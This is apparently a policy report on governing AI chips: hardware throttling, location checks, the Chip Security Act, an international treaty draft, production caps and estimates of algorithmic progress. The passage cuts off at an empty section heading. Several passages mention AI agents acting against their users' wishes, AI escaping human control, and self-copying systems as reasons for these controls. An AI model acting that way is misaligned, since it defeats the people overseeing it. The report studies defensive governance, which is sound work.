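In an agreement between rival states, establishing trust in the device may be harder than engineering it. In *Part III* of a series on the design, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suppose, for illustration, that using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the device's cost.

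Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, the probability of catching at least one of *n* compromised devices would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The sampling would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device if 1,000 were compromised and more than 99% if 5,000 were, but only 1% if ten were. It would deter a state that wanted a secret training cluster, which needs thousands of devices, but would offer much less protection against the theft of a single model. Aarne and Petrie accept that some small amounts of compute would remain outside the system, and think consumer GPUs could probably be exempt.

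### Slowing a chip without stopping it

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a way to slow AI work by varying amounts while the chip keeps running. Switching off the chip would also stop every harmless program running on it. Ma and Forzani want to guard against AI agents that act against their users' wishes as well as human misuse, so they put the controls in circuits that no software on the computer can reach.

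One proposed design limits the chip's fast memory. A language model first reads the prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. Reading the prompt reuses a lot of data, so it slows down when the chip has less of a shared memory called the L2 cache. Writing the answer leaves the chip little other work to do while it waits for data, so it slows down when the cache responds slowly. In simulations, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% when reading the prompt and hardly affected writing the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly reduced performance by 80% when writing the answer and hardly affected reading the prompt. Two further controls limit how much data moves through the L2 cache and through the small memories beside the processors.

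An 80% loss in performance makes a task take five times as long, which could give people time to investigate a suspicious agent. The new circuits need fewer than about 10,000 basic storage elements, a negligible number on a modern GPU. Performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at an A100's usual speed.

These results come from a simulated A100, a chip released in 2020. They show that the controls can affect one phase of a language model more than the other, but not that they can distinguish AI from other programs. The main tests used matrix multiplication, which many scientific programs also depend on, so those programs would probably slow down too. Ma and Forzani also leave open how to detect a dangerous program, and without a reliable detector, someone would have to decide when to use the controls.

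### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the only one of these designs close to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop advanced chips from reaching China illegally. The original Senate text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

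In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a full text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The term covers signal-delay checks, on-site audits and regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, so a chip could comply without any new feature.

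The June text does not cover consumer GPUs because it excludes any product "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", whatever its speed. The export rules are stricter, so an RTX 4090 falls under them but would need no security mechanism under the Act. The Act also exempts chips inside the United States.

The text also does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks, but it does not clearly forbid officials from requiring them later. The department could demand stronger mechanisms after further study, and could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and other conditions were met.

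Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the bill is too slow and too weak. Under the March version, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. "Periodic" audits might not be a surprise, so operators could prepare for them. Rehman also wants the government to be required to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, because a future treaty could rely on it. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the four-year estimate does follow from the bill's text. Under the June version, the final rule "may" require companies to report failed checks, whereas the March version made this mandatory.

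The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but two and a half weeks later it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. This makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain, at least for basic location checks.

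The Act was not yet law as of 4 December 2026. Unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had just agreed to include it in the final defence bill, and that the Act had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet released this year's final text.

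### Kill switches and security flaws

In August 2025, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a remote off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable chips in hospitals, air-traffic systems and scientific laboratories. Its main precedent was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and people distrusted it because of the government's access.

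A strong argument against expiring licences is that a fault at the licensing authority could stop a hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's. Supporters reply that a licence could require signatures from several governments, and that open-source designs would let outsiders look for flaws. Requiring several signatures would make abuse harder, but it would also make a dispute or technical fault more likely to delay a renewal.

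The argument is much weaker against location checks, which do not let anyone turn off a chip. In its statement, Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers know about and choose to use. Customers know about Fleet Intelligence, but neoclouds abroad can no longer choose whether to use it. Nvidia also has a commercial interest here, since foreign buyers may avoid chips that the American government can disable.

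Even a reporting feature could introduce a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the United States and its allies would use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw might locate chips in military systems or disable them. The centre was criticising the original Senate bill, under which officials would have studied ways to modify a chip's functions. Under the June text, officials must give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks when they consider stronger mechanisms. Audits add no code to a chip, whereas signal-delay checks add some risk that independent testing could reduce but not remove.

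Nvidia once tried to restrict a single use of its chips by adding a limiter to the RTX 3060 that slowed Ethereum mining, because miners were buying large numbers of gaming cards. It later extended the limiter to other models. The limiter did not slow games, but miners had defeated it by mid-2022.

This is a discouraging precedent for any plan to block one kind of calculation and allow the rest. However, Nvidia was protecting its supply of gaming cards rather than national security, and it had sold the cards to millions of people whom nobody could inspect. A data-centre operator has more to lose if an inspector finds altered chips. Ansari therefore thinks mechanisms should aim to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspections do, and need not withstand every attack. That works only where inspectors can examine the chips, so it would suit a treaty with monitored data centres better than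 efforts to catch smugglers.

### Surveillance and foreign control

A chip that reports on its work may reveal trade secrets or personal data. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would receive the information, how much those recipients need and how they would protect it. The researchers suggest collecting only a few facts, such as whether a training run had passed a threshold, or occasional snapshots of the model's weights, but not the training data. Reporting that a run had passed a threshold is fairly harmless, but a snapshot of the weights is a copy of the developer's product. Ansari describes another proposal, in which the chip would compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights that inspectors could later compare with the developer's records.

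Location checks reveal less, but a government register of every advanced chip abroad and its user would still be a valuable target for spies, and it could help an oppressive government find laboratories it disliked. Bernabei and colleagues point out that leading AI companies have offered to work with the government on safety, so their resistance may be milder than privacy advocates expect. The offer is little evidence of how those companies' customers would react, since they had no part in it.

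Foreign governments also object that if American officials could disable chips remotely, every country that bought them would depend on American goodwill for part of its infrastructure. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, work with the consent of the states they visit and cannot shut down a reactor from abroad. Giving several governments a say over licences could spread the power, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail, and Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason.

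### Chips already sold

Circuits built into new chips cannot limit chips that are already in use. Software can limit some of them. Fleet Intelligence, for example, runs on the Hopper chips that Nvidia has sold since 2022, but only if the operator installs it. Aarne and Petrie propose that states register large stocks of older chips so that no one could use them to build a secret cluster.

This problem shrinks each year as the industry grows. If the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5x a year, the chips sold before any given date would provide about 16% of the world's AI computing power two years later and less than 3% after four, even if none wore out. But the new mechanisms are years from production, and manufacturers will sell many more chips without them until then. If governments also capped production, the older chips would remain a large share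 of the total for much longer, and any agreement would have to address them directly.

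## Proposals that cap, consolidate or halt the chip supply

Some proposals would put every large cluster under international supervision, limit how many chips factories make, or stop production. Most of their supporters believe AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, so they accept restrictions far stricter than any in export law.

### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. It contains the full text of a treaty to be led by the United States and China. The paper defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which Scher and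 colleagues think could take decades.

The rules for a training run depend on its size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first show inspectors its code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
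- For models that already exist, it bans further training of more than 10²³ FLOP.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a hundredth of the threshold in American state laws. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including some that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can predict what a model of a given size will be able to do, and because they expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect. Developers could not avoid it by switching to 8-bit numbers, since each 8-bit operation would count in full.

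To enforce these limits, inspectors must know where the chips are. The draft therefore allows clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only at declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their combined total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, is about 253,000. That is roughly a fiftieth of the US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working out how long a cluster would take to reach the ceiling. They assumed 8-bit training at half the rated speed.

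| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | None |

Sixteen H100s could still reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week. The deadlines come from an appendix and conflict with the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. The appendix looks more realistic, because small clusters are much harder to find than large ones.

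Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

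Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. The draft mainly restricts who may hold chips and how they use them. The council that runs the agreement, at first only the United States and China, could also choose to limit the number of AI chips made each year, while allowing for replacements and modest growth.

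### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues argue that limiting only the amount of calculation or only algorithmic progress would fail, because effective compute grows through both. If governments capped training runs but not research, developers would get more capability out of each permitted run. Developers would respond to restrictions on research alone by building larger clusters.

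They worry most that continued research would undermine the inspections. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a rate that other researchers dispute, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week without being inspected. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. An approach to AI that needed few chips to begin with would defeat the agreement.

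The draft therefore restricts research into four things:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI
- training spread over many small sites
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would sort this research into work that may continue under supervision and work that members must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain unrestricted.

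The restrictions on chip research would halt hardware progress, which few other proposals attempt. This agreement sets its limits in FLOP and H100-equivalents, so faster chips would not give anyone more legal computing power. Scher and colleagues want the research restrictions mainly to protect the inspections. More efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide, and a simpler manufacturing process could let new factories operate outside the monitored supply chain.

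Deciding which research to ban would be difficult. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up attention by using a chip's memory more efficiently. It does not reduce the FLOP in a training run, so it would not help a developer stay under the ceiling, but it would let a hidden cluster finish the run sooner. The draft leaves such cases to the technical body.

Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. The main chip companies have about a million employees, so monitoring the companies would be cheaper than monitoring the individuals. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

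They cite as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovers it, even in private research. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. The precedent is also weaker for AI, because the basic methods are already public and millions of people know them. A ban could slow new discoveries but not make existing knowledge secret again.

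### Why existing chips would keep running

Destroying the world's AI chips would lengthen the breakout time, the time a country that abandoned the agreement would need to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that without chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more just to build the necessary infrastructure. A country with existing chips could move much faster. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, running at a third of its rated speed, could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 12 days.

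Scher and colleagues accept this risk in their draft so that people can keep using today's AI systems. Countries therefore give up less under the agreement, and they have a reason to join because members keep their chips while outsiders cannot buy more. Scher and colleagues also expect inspectors to notice a violation in time for other countries to respond. Before withdrawing, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, although they admit that such rules did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and testing a bomb.

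Inspectors would need to be present until chips have secure built-in controls. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five more years to develop controls that could withstand a state trying to avoid detection. In the meantime, inspectors could slow the links between chips or restrict the number formats chips accept. Many scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about 15 times more slowly than the 16-bit numbers common in AI. A chip restricted to 64-bit numbers could therefore still run weather forecasts but would be poor at training language models. If no method gave enough certainty, the owner would have to switch the chips off while inspectors watched.

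All this assumes that running existing models is safe. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that they did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement is more than a year old, and AI companies are trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, inspectors would have to check what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training new ones, and there would be less reason to leave the chips on.

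Some critics think older chips are not worth tracking, because new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. That is correct for a single secret training run, which needs the same amount of computation however many chips others have.

### What the draft says about consumer hardware

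The draft has no general exemption for consumer GPUs. It counts any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, and it measures a cluster by its total performance. By TPP, a cluster of RTX 4090 gaming cards would exceed the limit at 48 cards. A gamer with one card would have nothing to declare, but a business with hundreds of cards in one building would need to move them to a monitored site or open the building to inspectors.

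Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A single RTX 4090 has a third of an H100's TPP, so ordinary sales of gaming cards would not be monitored. A buyer could collect cards one at a time, and the draft relies partly on whistleblowers to expose this. It also allows for future restrictions on research into consumer hardware that is good at training AI.

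If algorithms kept improving, people might eventually be able to train dangerous models on ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They give this as a reason to restrict research early.

### Other proposals for limiting the chip stock

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that governments should shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The cap would fall as algorithms improved. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

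In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares suggest requiring international monitoring for anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Eight of these GPUs are equivalent to about two dozen RTX 4090s, and are half the draft agreement's limit. They would also outlaw publishing research into more powerful and efficient AI methods. The agreement's drafters say they might also have to lower their limit to eight.

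*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposes a falling cap. States would ban training above one compute threshold and regulate it above another, and they would lower both as algorithms improved. A falling cap compensates for better algorithms without banning research, but governments must find smaller and smaller clusters as it falls.

Two other plans would regulate large-scale computing through licences. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require approval before training and a register of chip locations. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running it. The training cap is a thousand times the draft agreement's and twice the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. The cap on running models covers systems that become more capable by computing more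 during use, which a training cap would miss. Aguirre proposes that the chips themselves enforce both caps, for example by not connecting to chips outside an approved list.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would forbid training general AI systems with more than 10²⁵ FLOP unless developers could guarantee their safety. An international agency would also have to approve training runs for models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters. That is an eighth of the size of Llama 3 8B, so the agency would have to review many harmless models. PauseAI also suggests considering limits on published algorithms, chip design and lithography (the process that prints circuits on silicon), in case consumer hardware one day becomes powerful enough to train a superintelligence.

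### Production quotas and a full halt

Most of these plans would not limit the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven would register where chips are, while only two, including the draft agreement, would cap production.

The other, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), makes quotas central to its plan. Chip-producing countries would agree on a total and divide it among their manufacturers, who would need a licence to make high-performance AI chips. Inspectors would compare factory records with shipments. The plan is modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, and OPEC, whose members coordinate how much oil they produce.

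Like OPEC's oil quotas, a quota on chips would give producers a reason to cheat. A shortage raises prices, so manufacturers might earn as much from fewer chips, but anyone who secretly made extra ones would earn more too. If the quota counted chips, manufacturers could put more performance into each one. A quota measured in H100-equivalents would avoid this, and would cap the chip stock's growth without a separate ban on better designs.

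A stricter version would halt all production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. Its supporters argue that safety measures at leading companies achieve little if freely available models catch up within months, and that a shortage of chips would hold back every developer. They also think factories are easier to control than data centres. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a modern chip factory costs $10–20 billion, and ASML's most advanced machines already have remote off switches. But China makes AI chips without those machines, so a worldwide halt would need its agreement.

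A production halt would not stop large training runs on its own. At a third of its rated speed, the largest existing data centre could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the size of Grok 4's, in less than eight months. The halt would prevent anyone from building even larger clusters with new chips, and the existing stock would shrink as chips wore out. Hospitals and weather services would eventually run short of replacement chips too. Scher and colleagues would ban production only if monitoring it proved infeasible, because they want permitted uses to keep benefiting from new chips.

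In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in the United States, and more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national halt. Many supporters worry more about electricity prices, water use or jobs than about superintelligence. A national moratorium would limit where companies can install chips, but factories could keep making them and companies could install them in other countries. It would slow AI worldwide only if those countries lacked the electricity or buildings to take the extra chips. It would also block new data centres for ordinary business computing unless lawmakers exempted them.

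| Proposal | Restriction on hardware | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article | Closes large clusters, tracks all GPU sales | Access |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Monitors anyone with more than eight top GPUs | Access |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Bans training above a falling threshold | Access |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licenses training, registers chips | Access |
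| *Keep the Future Human* | Caps the compute and speed of each AI system | Access |
| PauseAI | Bans large training runs; may later limit chip design and lithography | Access; later quality and chip research |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Sets production quotas, controls exports | Number and access |
| Scher and colleagues | Consolidates clusters, restricts chip research, may cap production | Access, quality and chip research; possibly number |
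| Production halt | Stops new data-centre AI chips | Number |
| Data-centre moratorium | Stops new sites in one country | Access, by location |

### Finding hidden clusters

A state could sign an agreement and still keep a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten divide preventing this into three tasks: supervising declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think governments could manage the first two even if a dangerous model came to need much less compute. Inspectors could shut a declared site down completely, and a few factories produce nearly all new chips. Hidden chips become harder to find as clusters shrink, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of an agreement to fail first.

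Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s is over 600 times lower. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts before cooling, which many ordinary buildings can supply.

Sales records can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. For the rest it could give only a country or a broad category, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI worked from public information, whereas governments could also demand company records and question staff. Even so, smugglers may have taken 140,000 chips to China in 2024, enough for 8,750 clusters of 16.

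Scher and colleagues accept that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They propose combining many methods, including publicly funded chip buybacks, undercover operations against smugglers, and asylum for whistleblowers. They also argue that one small cluster is not very dangerous while research restrictions hold, because it would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's controls on chips and research therefore depend on each other. Research into training across many sites would let a state combine hidden clusters, and inspectors enforcing the ban on such research would have trouble seeing inside a secret laboratory.

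The draft's rules on surprise inspections have a serious weakness. Every council member must consent to an inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors would also need the approval of the country they were visiting. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and a veto would itself look suspicious. But a decision to attack might then rest on suspicion rather than evidence.

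The draft allows members to respond to a superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, the seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues think stating this openly makes deterrence more credible and abuse less likely, because each attack would need a public justification and a review. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a similar strike on a nuclear-armed state would carry a much greater risk of war.

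### Power and the cost to science and industry

An authority would have a great deal of power if it knew where every large cluster was, reviewed training code and questioned researchers. Only the United States and China would hold vetoes at first, although the agreement would bind every member. Either country could block the other's permitted training runs, or use an inspection to learn about a rival's products.

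Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence first might gain unrivalled power. They think that could be between one and ten people under current conditions. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency. The strength of their reply depends on how likely superintelligence is. If it is near, the agreement prevents a greater concentration of power, but if it is decades away or impossible, people would live under extra surveillance for little protection.

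The main burden on science would be supervision rather than a ban. The draft's definition of a cluster covers every supercomputer, including those used only for climate modelling or aircraft design. Their owners would have to declare them and admit inspectors, who might be foreign. Military and intelligence agencies could ask for less intrusive checks, but not for a complete exemption. Researchers could apply for permission to train large models for safe purposes. Progress towards better AI chips would stop, so scientists who use the same chips for simulations would not get better ones either.

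Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and forgo some benefits of more capable AI, but they do not quantify these losses. Supporters of a full production halt speak of costs in the trillions of dollars and think the risk of extinction justifies them. Scher and colleagues also weigh the costs against the risk, using a 10% chance of extinction, which they say society would never tolerate from a nuclear reactor. This comparison is only as reliable as the 10% estimate, which comes from surveys and expert opinion, not from a record of accidents.

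The burden of the restrictions also depends on how long they last. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear under what conditions governments should relax such limits. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for years of success in solving AI control problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single development project under worldwide supervision. Experts could disagree for years about whether these conditions had been met. Since the council decides by consensus, either power could keep the restrictions in place after the other wanted to end them.

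Supporters often point to earlier treaties. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, which shows that states have accepted limits below what they already had. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer. He uses these examples to show that similar agreements exist, but warns against concluding that the proposal is normal or that everyone knows how to carry it out.

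### How governments could lose the option

Governments can keep such an agreement possible without choosing it now. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

All five of the almost irreversible developments involve software: continued progress in algorithms, new approaches that need much less compute, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI systems that can survive and copy themselves without human help. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, help build another model that could, or be modified to do either. Losing track of chips is difficult to reverse, but officials can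 still find and seize a chip, while they have no comparable way to remove a published method.

A dangerous model would be a problem even if its developer agreed to delete it, because no one knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a hidden copy of that size, and the draft agreement would leave a cluster that small unmonitored.

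A state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips in secret beforehand, so even discussing a cap could make one harder to enforce. Military data centres also make enforcement harder, since armies may refuse to let rivals count their chips. People and businesses will also oppose restrictions more as they come to depend on AI.

Nobody can say in advance when it will be too late, so Barnett recommends acting early with measures that cost little:

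- finding out where existing chips are
- requiring tamper-resistant location checks in new chips
- encouraging small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them
- keeping chipmaking equipment in countries that are likely to accept inspections
- requiring AI companies to report their models' capabilities and their chip stocks

These steps would help even a government that never wanted a halt, because officials need the same information to enforce export controls or supervise large training runs. But steering small customers towards rented chips would give more power to the few companies that own the largest data centres. The Chip Security Act would require security checks only for chips abroad, while most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres.

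## Do algorithms keep improving when chips are restricted?

A limit on chips leaves developers free to look for methods that need less compute. If they find such methods quickly, the limit will constrain them much less within a few years. Researchers disagree about how fast developers find these methods. Almost all their data come from a period when leading developers had more compute every year, so none of the estimates directly shows what would happen under a cap.

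### How fast algorithms have improved

The usual figure of 3x a year comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, and a total of about 22,000x from 2012 to 2023. Later models were usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that correcting for this could cut the total by about a factor of ten.

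Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another approach. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to match a given capability fell each year by a factor of

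e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Small errors in k have a large effect because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give about 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The estimate of k depends on twelve models, so 6x is a weak central estimate, though it suggests that 3x is not an upper limit.

The 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates 16x to 60x for catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Distillation may explain part of the difference from Ho and colleagues' estimate, because they left out distilled models.

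Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list two more estimates, 3.5x and 10x a year, which cover all of training, not just its first stage. They also note that the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5x a year for a fixed target.

Some developers benefit more from better algorithms than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by 7.5x, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000x. Yet developers differed by up to 61x in the compute they needed for the same capability. If much of that difference comes from trade secrets, a country short of chips cannot make up for the shortage just by reading published papers.

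### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Using a single yearly rate means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. To drop that assumption, researchers treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C). If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some result, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). An improvement is scale-dependent if f(C) grows with C. Such an improvement might cut compute tenfold in a large data centre but only twofold on a few chips.

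In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for such effects by replacing the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older ones and measuring how much more compute the result needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

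They then added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only part of the network, about 3x for better data, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That is less than 100x, compared with the 22,000x in the 2024 study. To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each type:

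reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

Reducible loss is the part of the prediction error that more training can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows. At equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows with the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer built with the components of 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the benefit of the refinements since then seems to depend little on scale.

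The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9x at a high loss and 29x at a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017 gives about 77x. For 2023, the study assumes training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and attributes 352x to the first transformers.

A second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020 researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in the paper known as Chinchilla, that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. This correction produced a 3.7x gain by 2023. Improvements that do not depend on scale contribute a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale.

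The 3,360x total is extrapolated from much smaller runs. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, which implies a run of roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and 2023's runs were about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents changes by a quarter, the total could be as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x, even with the curve fixed at a measured point. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have performed better. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in all these variants, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

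The measured yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model every year with more compute but otherwise the same methods, its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but remain a constant 2x better than an ordinary transformer. Yearly estimates therefore count some gains as new progress when they come from an old invention becoming more valuable as compute grows. A cap on training compute would stop those gains.

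At the scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress in the study might come to only 20x, less than the 32x that hardware gains from a decade of Moore's law. But the GPT-2 figure of 2.5x a year is evidence against a standstill, because it starts after the transformer's invention and holds the target fixed. The figure measures training time, so it may also include methods such as FlashAttention that make training faster without reducing the FLOP used.

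### Improvements that work on small models

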